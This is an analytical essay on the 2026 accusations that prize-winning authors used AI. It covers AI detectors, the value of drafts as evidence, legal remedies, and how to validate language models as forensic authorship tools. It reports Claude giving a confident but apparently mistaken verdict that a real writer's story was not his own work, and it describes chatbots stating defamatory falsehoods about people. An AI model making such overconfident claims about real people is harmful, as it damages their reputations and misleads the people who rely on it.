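*C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, is about a man who flees Haiti for Canada, and was one of the most successful French novels of autumn 2026. On 21 September, an anonymous X account with 92 followers claimed that AI had written almost all of it, and posted screenshots from the AI detector Pangram as proof. Samuel Fitoussi, a conservative columnist, first denied any connection with the account, then admitted he was one of several people behind it. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (de Vignemont, 2026) presents the accusation as a political attack on a black immigrant's book about migration. Fitoussi says neither the book's subject nor Orélien's politics prompted the accusation. His motive does not affect whether Pangram's score was right.

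Four days later the Goncourt Academy dropped the novel from the longlist for France's leading literary prize. Citing researchers and journalists, it said that AI had "in all likelihood very largely" produced the book. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* notes that different detectors had given different results. The Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, later said in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) that everything had pointed the same way whichever detector one used. The public record does not support him, though he may have seen tests other than those newspapers ran.

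Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, suspended his promotional tour but said it could neither confirm nor rule out the claims, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). His French publisher, Grasset, declared its "absolute trust" in his writing. A smaller prize in Strasbourg also suspended the novel.

Orélien replied in detail on 13 October. He said he might have used AI tools for research, for example on foreign idioms, but that no machine had written a single sentence. He also said he began the book in 2017 and had a first draft in 2019, according to 24matins' *Thélyson Orélien nie l’IA dans son roman, mais admet des plagiats* (2026).

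In the same statement he admitted to plagiarism in earlier work. Journalists had found that a column he published in 2013 was almost entirely a translation of an article from a Philippine newspaper, and that a prize-winning novella from 2010 contained phrases from a French book of 1960. Anyone can verify this by comparing the texts. The plagiarism makes his word less reliable, but it isn't evidence that a machine wrote the novel. Claudel gave both the suspicion of AI and the plagiarism as reasons for the exclusion, so readers can't tell whether the AI evidence alone would have been enough.

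The Academy could compare Orélien's book with the other 15 novels on the longlist, which also went through Pangram. Claudel said they passed easily apart from a few trivial traces. The comparison is useful because these are recent French literary novels, much closer to Orélien's book than the English texts in the large tests. But with only 15 novels, Pangram's false positive rate on such books could be as high as 18%, even if people wrote all of them and it flagged none.

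The Academy then gave the prize to Philippe Jaenada, who said on the radio the next day that he had used AI in his novel to "play with the reader", according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026). An open literary game is different from secretly having a machine write the book, but a prize that excludes one novel for machine writing and honours another that contains some AI text needs a rule about how much is allowed.

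### The Commonwealth and Caine prizes

Jamir Nazir of Trinidad won the Caribbean round of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". Soon after *Granta* published the story in May, readers accused him of using AI, citing its style and sharing detector results. Every winning story since 2012 was run through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged his story and those of two other writers as at least partly AI-generated. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that the stories were tested without the writers' express permission.

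*Granta* asked Claude, whose answer was that the story was almost certainly not one person's unaided work. Rausing acknowledged that such AI-generated criticism might itself reflect bias, and kept the stories online until the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had reached a conclusion. Nazir insisted the work was his own. The foundation examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines and concluded that none of the winners had used AI. It then named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

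Claude and the foundation can't both be right. The foundation had much more evidence, because it saw the drafts and Claude saw only the finished story. If the foundation is right, Claude's "almost certainly" was a confident mistake about a real person. That would also weaken the defence of *Granta* by Desai and colleagues, who say the magazine was only a few months early.

In October a similar dispute began over the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the winning story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. He denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life. After a month of interviews and an analysis of his drafts' metadata, the prize let the award stand. The investigators found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours (NPR, *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). Shortlisted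 writers and the publishers who submit stories will now have to make declarations about AI (Mutsaka, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, 2026).

*The Atlantic* defended its article by noting that Pangram had rated the work of all 25 previous winners as entirely human. The check is sensible because it uses similar stories by similar writers, but a detector that flags none of 25 could still have a false positive rate of up to 11%. Nearly all of those stories also date from before ChatGPT and have been public for years, which makes them an easier test than a new story.

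Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called the accusations racism. NPR notes that all the writers accused in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite. Even a detector equally accurate for everyone would produce this pattern if people mostly checked black writers' books. At the Goncourt, the rest of the longlist was run through the detector only after Orélien had been singled out. The Caine Prize is a weaker example because it is for African writing, so any accused winner would be African.

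### What drafts and typing records can prove

The evidence that cleared Nazir and Kundizeza was a record of their writing. Such a record is probably the best evidence most writers can offer, but a cheat can fake one, as a student can fake a version history. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), which summarizes a *WIRED* article, reports Spero's point that a program can even do the typing. Honest records also have gaps, because writers switch between documents and dictate notes into their phones. Several companies now sell software that logs a writer's work. The developer of one such product, ObraVera, acknowledges that it can show who registered a text and when, but not whether AI wrote it.

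The strongest record is a draft that somebody else has held since before ChatGPT was released. If Orélien emailed his 2019 draft to a friend, the email provider's copy would show that no chatbot wrote those pages. It would not cover later revisions, and a writer who began a novel in 2024 cannot have such a record.

How much a writer's drafts should change anyone's mind depends on how reliable the detector is. Suppose a detector catches 97% of machine-written stories, and 2% of the stories it checks are machine-written. It flags a writer's story, and she shows drafts that are ten times as likely when the writer wrote the story as when a machine did.

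| False positive rate on stories like hers | Chance that a machine wrote it, after the flag | After the drafts as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 66% |
| 1% | 66% | 17% |

Two reasonable people could therefore see the same score and drafts and reach opposite conclusions. Pangram claims that it wrongly flags 0.01% of human creative writing, and the large English tests found similarly low rates. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, says the guild has heard of several people whose own writing a detector labelled as AI. Such reports are consistent with Pangram's claim, because a tool with that error rate would still wrongly flag about a hundred of every million human texts it checked. The factor of ten for the drafts is also only a guess, because it depends on how often cheats can produce convincing drafts.

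Drafts help only if someone with the power to decide looks at them, as both short-story prizes did. Readers on social media don't have to, and the novelist Andrea Bartz told *WIRED* that some authors had received many bad reviews on Goodreads merely because their books sounded like AI. A publisher's contract may let it cancel a book without a hearing, and no ombudsman reviews the decision. Even Kundizeza, whose prize cleared him, says some people still believe the Pangram score. The Authors Guild opposes forcing writers to use authentication software, partly because it considers it unfair to make them prove they are human.

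### Suing the model's developer

A writer harmed by a false statement can sue for defamation. American law generally requires the writer to prove four things, each of which is difficult to show when the statement came from a chatbot. In the main example, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit and received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

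| What the plaintiff must show | Difficulty with a chatbot | What the court decided in *Walters* |
|---|---|---|
| A false, damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff | Users know that chatbots make mistakes | The journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings |
| Communication to someone else | Often only one user sees it | The journalist saw it but never published it |
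| Fault, which for a public figure means knowing the statement was false or recklessly ignoring the risk | No employee wrote or read it | Walters showed neither negligence nor the higher degree of fault |
| Harm, unless the law presumes it | The user may not have believed it | Walters had suffered no loss |

The ruling doesn't protect developers in every case. A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the journalist had quickly found out that the claim was false. A writer who lost a contract because an editor believed a chatbot would have a much stronger case on harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, makes a similar claim in its suit against Google, saying that customers cancelled after an AI summary wrongly stated that the state had sued the company. Other disputes end without a ruling, as when Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 after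 its chatbot had linked him to the attack on the US Capitol.

German law may be stricter. In September 2025 a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court treated the chatbot's statement as the company's own. An order like this may suit a misnamed scholar better than damages, since she mainly wants the error to stop.

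Defamation law fits Crawford's complaint badly in any case, because wrongly crediting someone with a respectable book doesn't usually damage their reputation. Britain and Australia also give people a right not to have work falsely attributed to them. The politician Alan Clark used it in 1998 against a newspaper that had printed spoof diaries under his name. But that right concerns works that exist, so it fits Crawford's case poorly, since her supposed book was only a title in a footnote.

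### Suing the person who repeated the claim

Whoever passed the claim on is often easier to sue. The law generally treats a person who repeats a defamatory statement as if they had made it. A columnist who publishes a chatbot's accusation reaches many more people than the chatbot did, and had a chance to check it first. The warning that helped OpenAI would count against the columnist, who would have known from it that the answer might be wrong. But American law protects people who merely repost someone else's accusation online, so the main target there is the person who wrote it.

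The wording also matters. "Pangram flags almost the entire story" is true if that was Pangram's result, but a court could still read it as an accusation. "AI wrote almost all of this book" is a direct claim about the author. A reviewer who says the prose sounds like a chatbot's, and quotes the passages, is probably expressing a protected opinion. When the head of a detection company announces a result, as Spero did with *Shy Girl*, he is speaking for himself and can't blame a user for misunderstanding the software.

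The burden of proof differs between countries. In the United States, a writer who sues over an accusation on a matter of public concern generally has to prove it false, so she again has to prove that she wrote her own book. In England, the accuser has to prove it true. This makes England a more attractive place for an accused novelist to sue, though she would still have to pay for the case and show serious harm to her reputation. A lost book deal would be good evidence of that harm.

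### Correcting false personal data

European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have false data corrected. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under this law on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted child murderer. The answer also included true details about his family and home town.

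A developer can't correct a model's knowledge one fact at a time. In an earlier dispute about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. Blocking would be a poor remedy for Crawford, because it would hide her real books along with the invented one.

The law is more useful against a publisher or prize that keeps records about a writer. She can demand a copy of what it holds on her, which may reveal which detector it used and what its staff wrote to one another. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, so a detector's score for a named writer's manuscript is presumably her personal data too. Getting the score removed would be harder. A note that Pangram returned 78% accurately records the result even if she wrote every word herself, so the organisation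 might only have to add that she disputes it. Newspapers can often rely on an exemption for journalism, which limits what she can do about the article that started the dispute.

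## What validation of a language model would have to show

The Goncourt Academy compared Orélien's book with 15 other novels, and *The Atlantic* pointed to 25 earlier winners of the Caine Prize. Both were rough attempts at validation, which means testing a method on cases with known answers, under conditions like those in which people will use it. Forensic scientists have published detailed requirements for validation. They wrote them for fingerprints, voices and DNA, but most also apply to language models.

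### Which requirements are binding

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which reviewed American forensic methods in 2016, proposed the most demanding requirements. For any method that compares features, PCAST called for experiments showing that the method is accurate enough for its purpose, and evidence that the examiner applied it properly in the specific case. The report is advisory, and PCAST left the legal standards to the courts.

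ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025) is an international standard on how experts get from observations to an opinion. It applies to all forensic disciplines, whether the opinion comes from human judgement or a statistical model, so in principle it covers authorship. ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 5* (2025) is about how to write clear, complete and impartial reports. Both are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an accrediting body requires them.

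The one document with legal force is the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), a code of practice for criminal cases in England and Wales. It requires compliance for handwriting analysis, exempts speech analysis and does not list authorship analysis. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code*, the Act behind the code defines forensic science activity broadly, so an authorship analysis for a criminal trial probably counts as forensic science, but the code sets no requirements for it. The current version also drops the compliance requirement for some activities that still need a suitable regulatory model, according to a UK government memorandum (2025). The October 2026 deadline for using likelihood ratios comes from guidance that the regulator issued in 2021, before the code had legal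 force.

The best guide to validating authorship judgments is probably *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021), which recommends how to decide whether a system is good enough for court. Much like the teacher, a voice expert has to compare a recording of an unknown speaker with one of a known speaker made under different conditions. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* calls for similar guidelines for texts, but researchers have not yet agreed on any. None of these documents is binding on schools, publishers or literary prizes.

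### Fixing the question and the tool

Suppose the teacher wants to know whether the pupil who wrote an in-class essay also wrote the unsigned one. A likelihood ratio needs a rival hypothesis, and "somebody else wrote it" is too vague. A teenager's style is evidence that the pupil wrote the unsigned essay if the alternative is any adult, but almost no evidence if the alternative is one of her classmates. Morrison and colleagues want the expert to state the relevant population, which is the group the writer would come from if the suspect is innocent. Here it would be the other 24 pupils, or the whole school if everyone could open the folder.

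The researchers then have to choose the exact model version, the prompt, and the settings. They also have to decide whether the model can search the web or remember earlier chats, how many times to ask it, and how to turn its answers into a verdict. Changing any of these choices afterwards produces a different method with an unknown error rate.

PCAST distinguishes objective methods, whose steps leave little room for judgement, from subjective ones, which depend on the examiner's judgement. A chat model doesn't fit neatly into either group. It runs automatically, but nobody has specified which features it compares or how similar two texts must be to count as a match. It should therefore be tested the way human examiners are. In an addendum to its report, PCAST says the only way to validate a subjective method is a black-box test, which measures how often examiners get the right answer.

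PCAST also wants researchers to settle the design and analysis in advance and not change them after seeing the results. This matters even more for chat models, because trying another prompt takes only a minute. If researchers try twenty prompts on the test essays and report the best one, some of its apparent accuracy will be luck, so they should develop the prompt on other essays.

### Choosing the texts

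In each test pair, Morrison and colleagues want one item to match the conditions of the disputed material and the other to match those of the known material. For the teacher, that means an essay typed at home and one handwritten in class, of about the right lengths and by pupils of about the right age. The teacher would learn very little from tests on pairs of newspaper columns. In Ishihara's experiment with Amazon reviews, using the wrong topics alone made the evidence worse than no evidence.

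It is unclear how close this match has to be. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* leaves open which differences a study can safely ignore, and suggests that newer systems may tolerate more of them. Morrison and colleagues accept that the expert has to make this judgement, but want the expert to disclose it to the court and describe the data. An expert who can't find or collect suitable data should not proceed with the analysis.

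If a model will be asked for a name, the study needs cases in which none of the available names is right. Researchers could give the model 25 in-class essays and leave out the true author's essay in half of the tests, so that the correct answer is "none of these". If the model will be asked to name an author without a list of candidates, the study needs many writers whom the model has never encountered. *Truesight*, a blog post proposing a benchmark that nobody had yet built, suggests recruiting private writers for this and scoring them separately from public ones. Such a test would show how often a model confidently names the wrong person when it has no basis for identifying the author. The largest study of chat models does not report this figure.

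The test texts also have to be new to the model. Morrison and colleagues go further and exclude any speaker whose recordings helped to train the system. That rule suits a case about a pupil who has published nothing, but not one about a famous novelist, whom a model may identify because it was trained on her other books. A study for the novelist's case should use unpublished texts by well-known novelists.

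Keeping the essays secret conflicts with another of PCAST's criteria, that other scientists should be able to get the data. If researchers post the essays online, developers may train the next model on them. Researchers could instead share the essays privately with other research groups and publish them after they finish using them for testing.

### Running the tests

PCAST cites an experiment by Itiel Dror and colleagues in which fingerprint examiners were influenced by knowing what other examiners had decided. The Forensic Science Regulator says that experts should guard against seeing information they don't need, such as previous convictions or the reasons why investigators suspect someone. For a chat model, such information includes a file name containing a pupil's name, saved memories, and a teacher's remark that she is suspicious. A script should submit the texts, so that nobody who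 knows the answers can give them away. Researchers could also measure the effect of suspicion by running every pair again with an added sentence accusing the pupil and counting how many answers change.

The model should be able to answer "cannot say", but those answers affect how its error rate should be calculated. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that returns 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct results. Its false positive rate could be reported as 1%, although every definite answer was wrong. PCAST therefore says the rate should be calculated from conclusive results only. If a model compares 1,000 pairs of essays by different pupils and answers "cannot say" for 600, "different" for 396 and "same" for 4, its false positive rate is 1% (4 of 400), not 0.4% (4 of 1,000).

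*Truesight* favors making the model choose an answer, because a model may not give an answer it is capable of giving. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but a school that would accept "cannot say" in a real case needs a test that accepts it too.

Asking the model five times about each of 1,000 pairs of essays produces 5,000 answers but only 1,000 tests. The repetitions measure whether the method is repeatable, which PCAST requires in addition to accuracy. If the school plans to act only when all five answers agree, the study should score that combined verdict. Researchers should also swap the order of the two essays, since a verdict that changes with the order can't be based purely on style.

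An average error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a model is tested on one essay by each of 1,000 pupils, 50 of whom are learning English, and it wrongly flags five essays, all by those 50. The overall error rate is 0.5%, but the rate for pupils learning English is 10%. Mikros wants validation to measure error and bias across different populations. He cites a study in which the same people wrote about the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English. A validation study should therefore report separate rates for each language, genre and range of lengths, and for groups such as autistic pupils where enough of them agree to take part.

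Finally, PCAST wants people with no stake in the result to run or oversee the study, and wants separate groups to reach similar results. A developer could still pay for the study, as drug companies pay for clinical trials that independent doctors conduct.

### How many texts are enough

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

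$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. PCAST thinks juries should hear this upper bound because telling them that a method made no errors would mislead them.

| Independent tests, all without error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 9,687 | 0.03% |
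| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Pangram made no false flags on 9,687 English documents, which supports a false positive rate below about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 documents with no false flags, 47,000 with one, or 63,000 with two. Even a detector with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 26% chance of failing the 30,000-document test by making at least one false flag.

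At the price in the largest test, running GPT-6.1 Sol on 30,000 documents would cost about $800. Finding 30,000 recent essays that are certain to have been written by humans would be much harder.

All of these figures assume that the tests are independent, but several essays by one student are not. In the earlier example, 20 students in every 1,000 have a style that sets off the detector half the time, and the detector never wrongly flags anyone else, so the true false positive rate is 1%. Suppose researchers collect 300 essays from each of 100 students, for a total of 30,000. There is a 13% chance that none of the students has that style, in which case the detector would make no errors and the researchers would report a rate below 0.01%, less than a hundredth of the true rate. A single essay from each of 300 students would be a better test in this example, because the chance of seeing no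 errors would be only 5%.

A cautious researcher would therefore count writers instead of essays, and take the same care when counting pairs. A thousand pupils can form almost half a million different-author pairs, but only 500 if each pupil appears in only one pair.

### Turning a stated confidence into a likelihood ratio

When a chat model says it is 90% sure that one pupil wrote both essays, the number has no established meaning until someone has checked it against known cases. Suppose researchers give the model 1,000 pairs by the same pupil and 1,000 pairs by different pupils. It states a confidence of about 90% for 400 of the same-author pairs and 20 of the different-author pairs. The likelihood ratio for that answer is

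$$\frac{400/1000}{20/1000} = 20$$

Both denominators include the pairs for which the model answered "cannot say". If the teacher has no other evidence about which of her 25 pupils wrote the unsigned essay, the prior odds against any one of them are 24 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 20 changes the odds that the pupil wrote it to 20 to 24, a probability of 45%. The pupil is still slightly more likely not to have written the essay, even though the model's answer sounded like 90%.

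Rare answers need more caution. Suppose the model outputs 99% for 100 of 1,000 same-author pairs and for none of 1,000 different-author pairs. The ratio appears infinite, but by the 3/*n* rule the true share among different-author pairs could be as high as 0.3%, so the study supports a ratio of only about 33. Morrison and colleagues recommend a similar check in court. If the ratios in validation never exceeded 100 and the case produces a ratio of 10,000, the expert should suspect a mistake.

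With enough data, researchers can fit a smooth curve instead of grouping the answers into bands. They need to test the curve on different pupils from those used to fit it, or the results will look too good. Morrison and colleagues would require a log-likelihood-ratio cost below 1, the level at which a method becomes uninformative, and no other sign that the ratios are too large or too small. They would not reject a method merely because its ratios are close to 1. Such ratios can still combine into strong evidence, since four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 81.

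### When the model changes

Each update to the model requires a new validation, even though the new version may well be better, because error rates and likelihood ratios apply only to the version tested. Accuracy at naming who wrote Reddit comments nearly doubled between two Claude models released less than two months apart, and users reported a sharp drop between two earlier ones. The meaning of a stated confidence can also change, so a 90% that once corresponded to a likelihood ratio of 20 might now correspond to 5.

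If the researchers have kept the essays secret, they can run the same ones through the new version and recalculate everything instead of designing a new study. A check on 300 essays isn't enough for a school that relies on a very low error rate, because even a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 1%.

Users often can't tell when a company has updated a model. A chat application may switch models without much notice, and a company may retire the validated version before a case reaches a hearing. But a laboratory can keep a copy of an openly available model and let the accused person's expert rerun the test years later. Even a stored model needs new tests from time to time, because pupils' writing changes, as does the prose of the chatbots they might be using.

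### How much validation each use needs

A model's answer needs the least validation when it is used only as a lead. Morrison and colleagues leave investigative uses out of their recommendations. If the teacher looks up the sources a model suggests, she only needs to know roughly how many she will have to check for each correct one. If a lead points to a person, a study should at least show that the model's suggestions are correct more often than chance for unknown writers and don't fall mostly on one group.

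A language model's answer can count as one item of evidence only if its likelihood ratio has been measured on texts like those in the case. The ratio can be modest, as long as whoever decides the case knows its size.

A detector must meet a much higher standard if its flag is to be the only ground for a finding. The table shows how low the false positive rate would have to be for a flag alone to reach a given probability of guilt, assuming that 2% of essays break a rule against machine writing and that the detector catches 85% of them.

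| Probability of guilt after a flag | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false positive rate | Writers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 931 | 0.09% | 3,300 |
| 99% | 4,851 | 0.018% | 17,000 |
| 99.9% | 48,951 | 0.0017% | 170,000 |

The last column counts separate writers who resemble the accused pupil. A school with many learners of English would need that many learners in the study, in addition to the native speakers. A large school system could probably recruit enough writers for the 95% row, but one in twenty flagged pupils would still be innocent. A study of school essays probably couldn't recruit enough for the 99.9% row, so a school that wants that much certainty would need other evidence.

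### The objection that human examiners do no better

Hardly any human expert on authorship could pass these tests. Looking back on the Barot case, Grant says he had compromised his analysis before he began it. Judicature's *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence* says that scientific tests do not give a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods admitted in American courts. Teachers who think an essay sounds wrong have no measured error rate either. It can seem unfair to require that a program be tested with 3,300 writers and to require no testing of people.

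Some practitioners also think the standard is too narrow. Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, consider how to validate experts who compare voices by ear and by acoustic measurement. In *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), a reply to Morrison, they favour testing the individual expert's competence and reject the idea that only one way of showing validity is acceptable. Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, objects that PCAST relied on studies that left out the second examiner who normally checks the work, so real error rates may be lower. He adds that such studies measure the analysts who took part, not the discipline as a whole.

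These points are reasonable for people, but they give little reason to exempt a language model from validation. Competence testing is itself a test with known answers. If a school has a second person review each flag, the study can include the reviewer and measure the whole procedure. The complaint about individual analysts hardly applies, because everyone who uses the same version of a model with the same prompt is in effect using the same analyst.

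The FBI tested 169 human examiners on 744 pairs of fingerprints and published the results. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, although Temple Law's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics* quotes its warning that the false positive rate was "substantial". The FBI's studies pointed to a rate of one in several hundred, while mock jurors in another study had guessed 1 in 5.5 million. A method can therefore be valid with a fairly high error rate, as long as the rate is known and is acceptable for the intended use.

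Long experience can't replace such a test. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. As PCAST points out, he had assumed that every mistake came to light. A company that estimated its detector's error rate by counting successful appeals would be making the same assumption.

The objection does hold against anyone who would ban an unvalidated model but trust a teacher whose judgment is also unvalidated. A good study would give the same pairs of essays to the model, experienced teachers and an ordinary stylometric program, and *Truesight* proposes similar comparisons. If the model made fewer mistakes than the teachers, a school would have good reason to prefer its opinion to theirs. The school still couldn't justify expelling a pupil on that opinion alone unless the model's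 error rate was low enough.

### Who is doing this work

In a presentation to a Justice Department commission, PCAST recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, continually evaluate forensic methods. For machine text, NIST has run a pilot evaluation called GenAI, in which some teams submitted programs that write summaries and others submitted programs meant to distinguish those summaries from human ones. The pilot is useful for comparing detectors, but short summaries are a poor substitute for school essays.

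*A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) advises laboratories on how to follow the new ISO standard. Nini, Ishihara and their colleagues published more tests of authorship methods in 2026, including work on likelihood ratios and on imitation by language models. They use the right statistics, but they mostly study stylometric programs.

The largest study of chat models has the opposite strengths. Desai and colleagues used fixed prompts, thousands of unpublished texts and repeated runs, and reported results by familiarity and type of text. But they didn't test whether two school essays share an author, and they didn't convert the models' confidence into likelihood ratios. Nobody seems to have combined the two approaches. An exam board may be best placed to do so, if it has kept supervised scripts and coursework that the same pupils wrote before ChatGPT.
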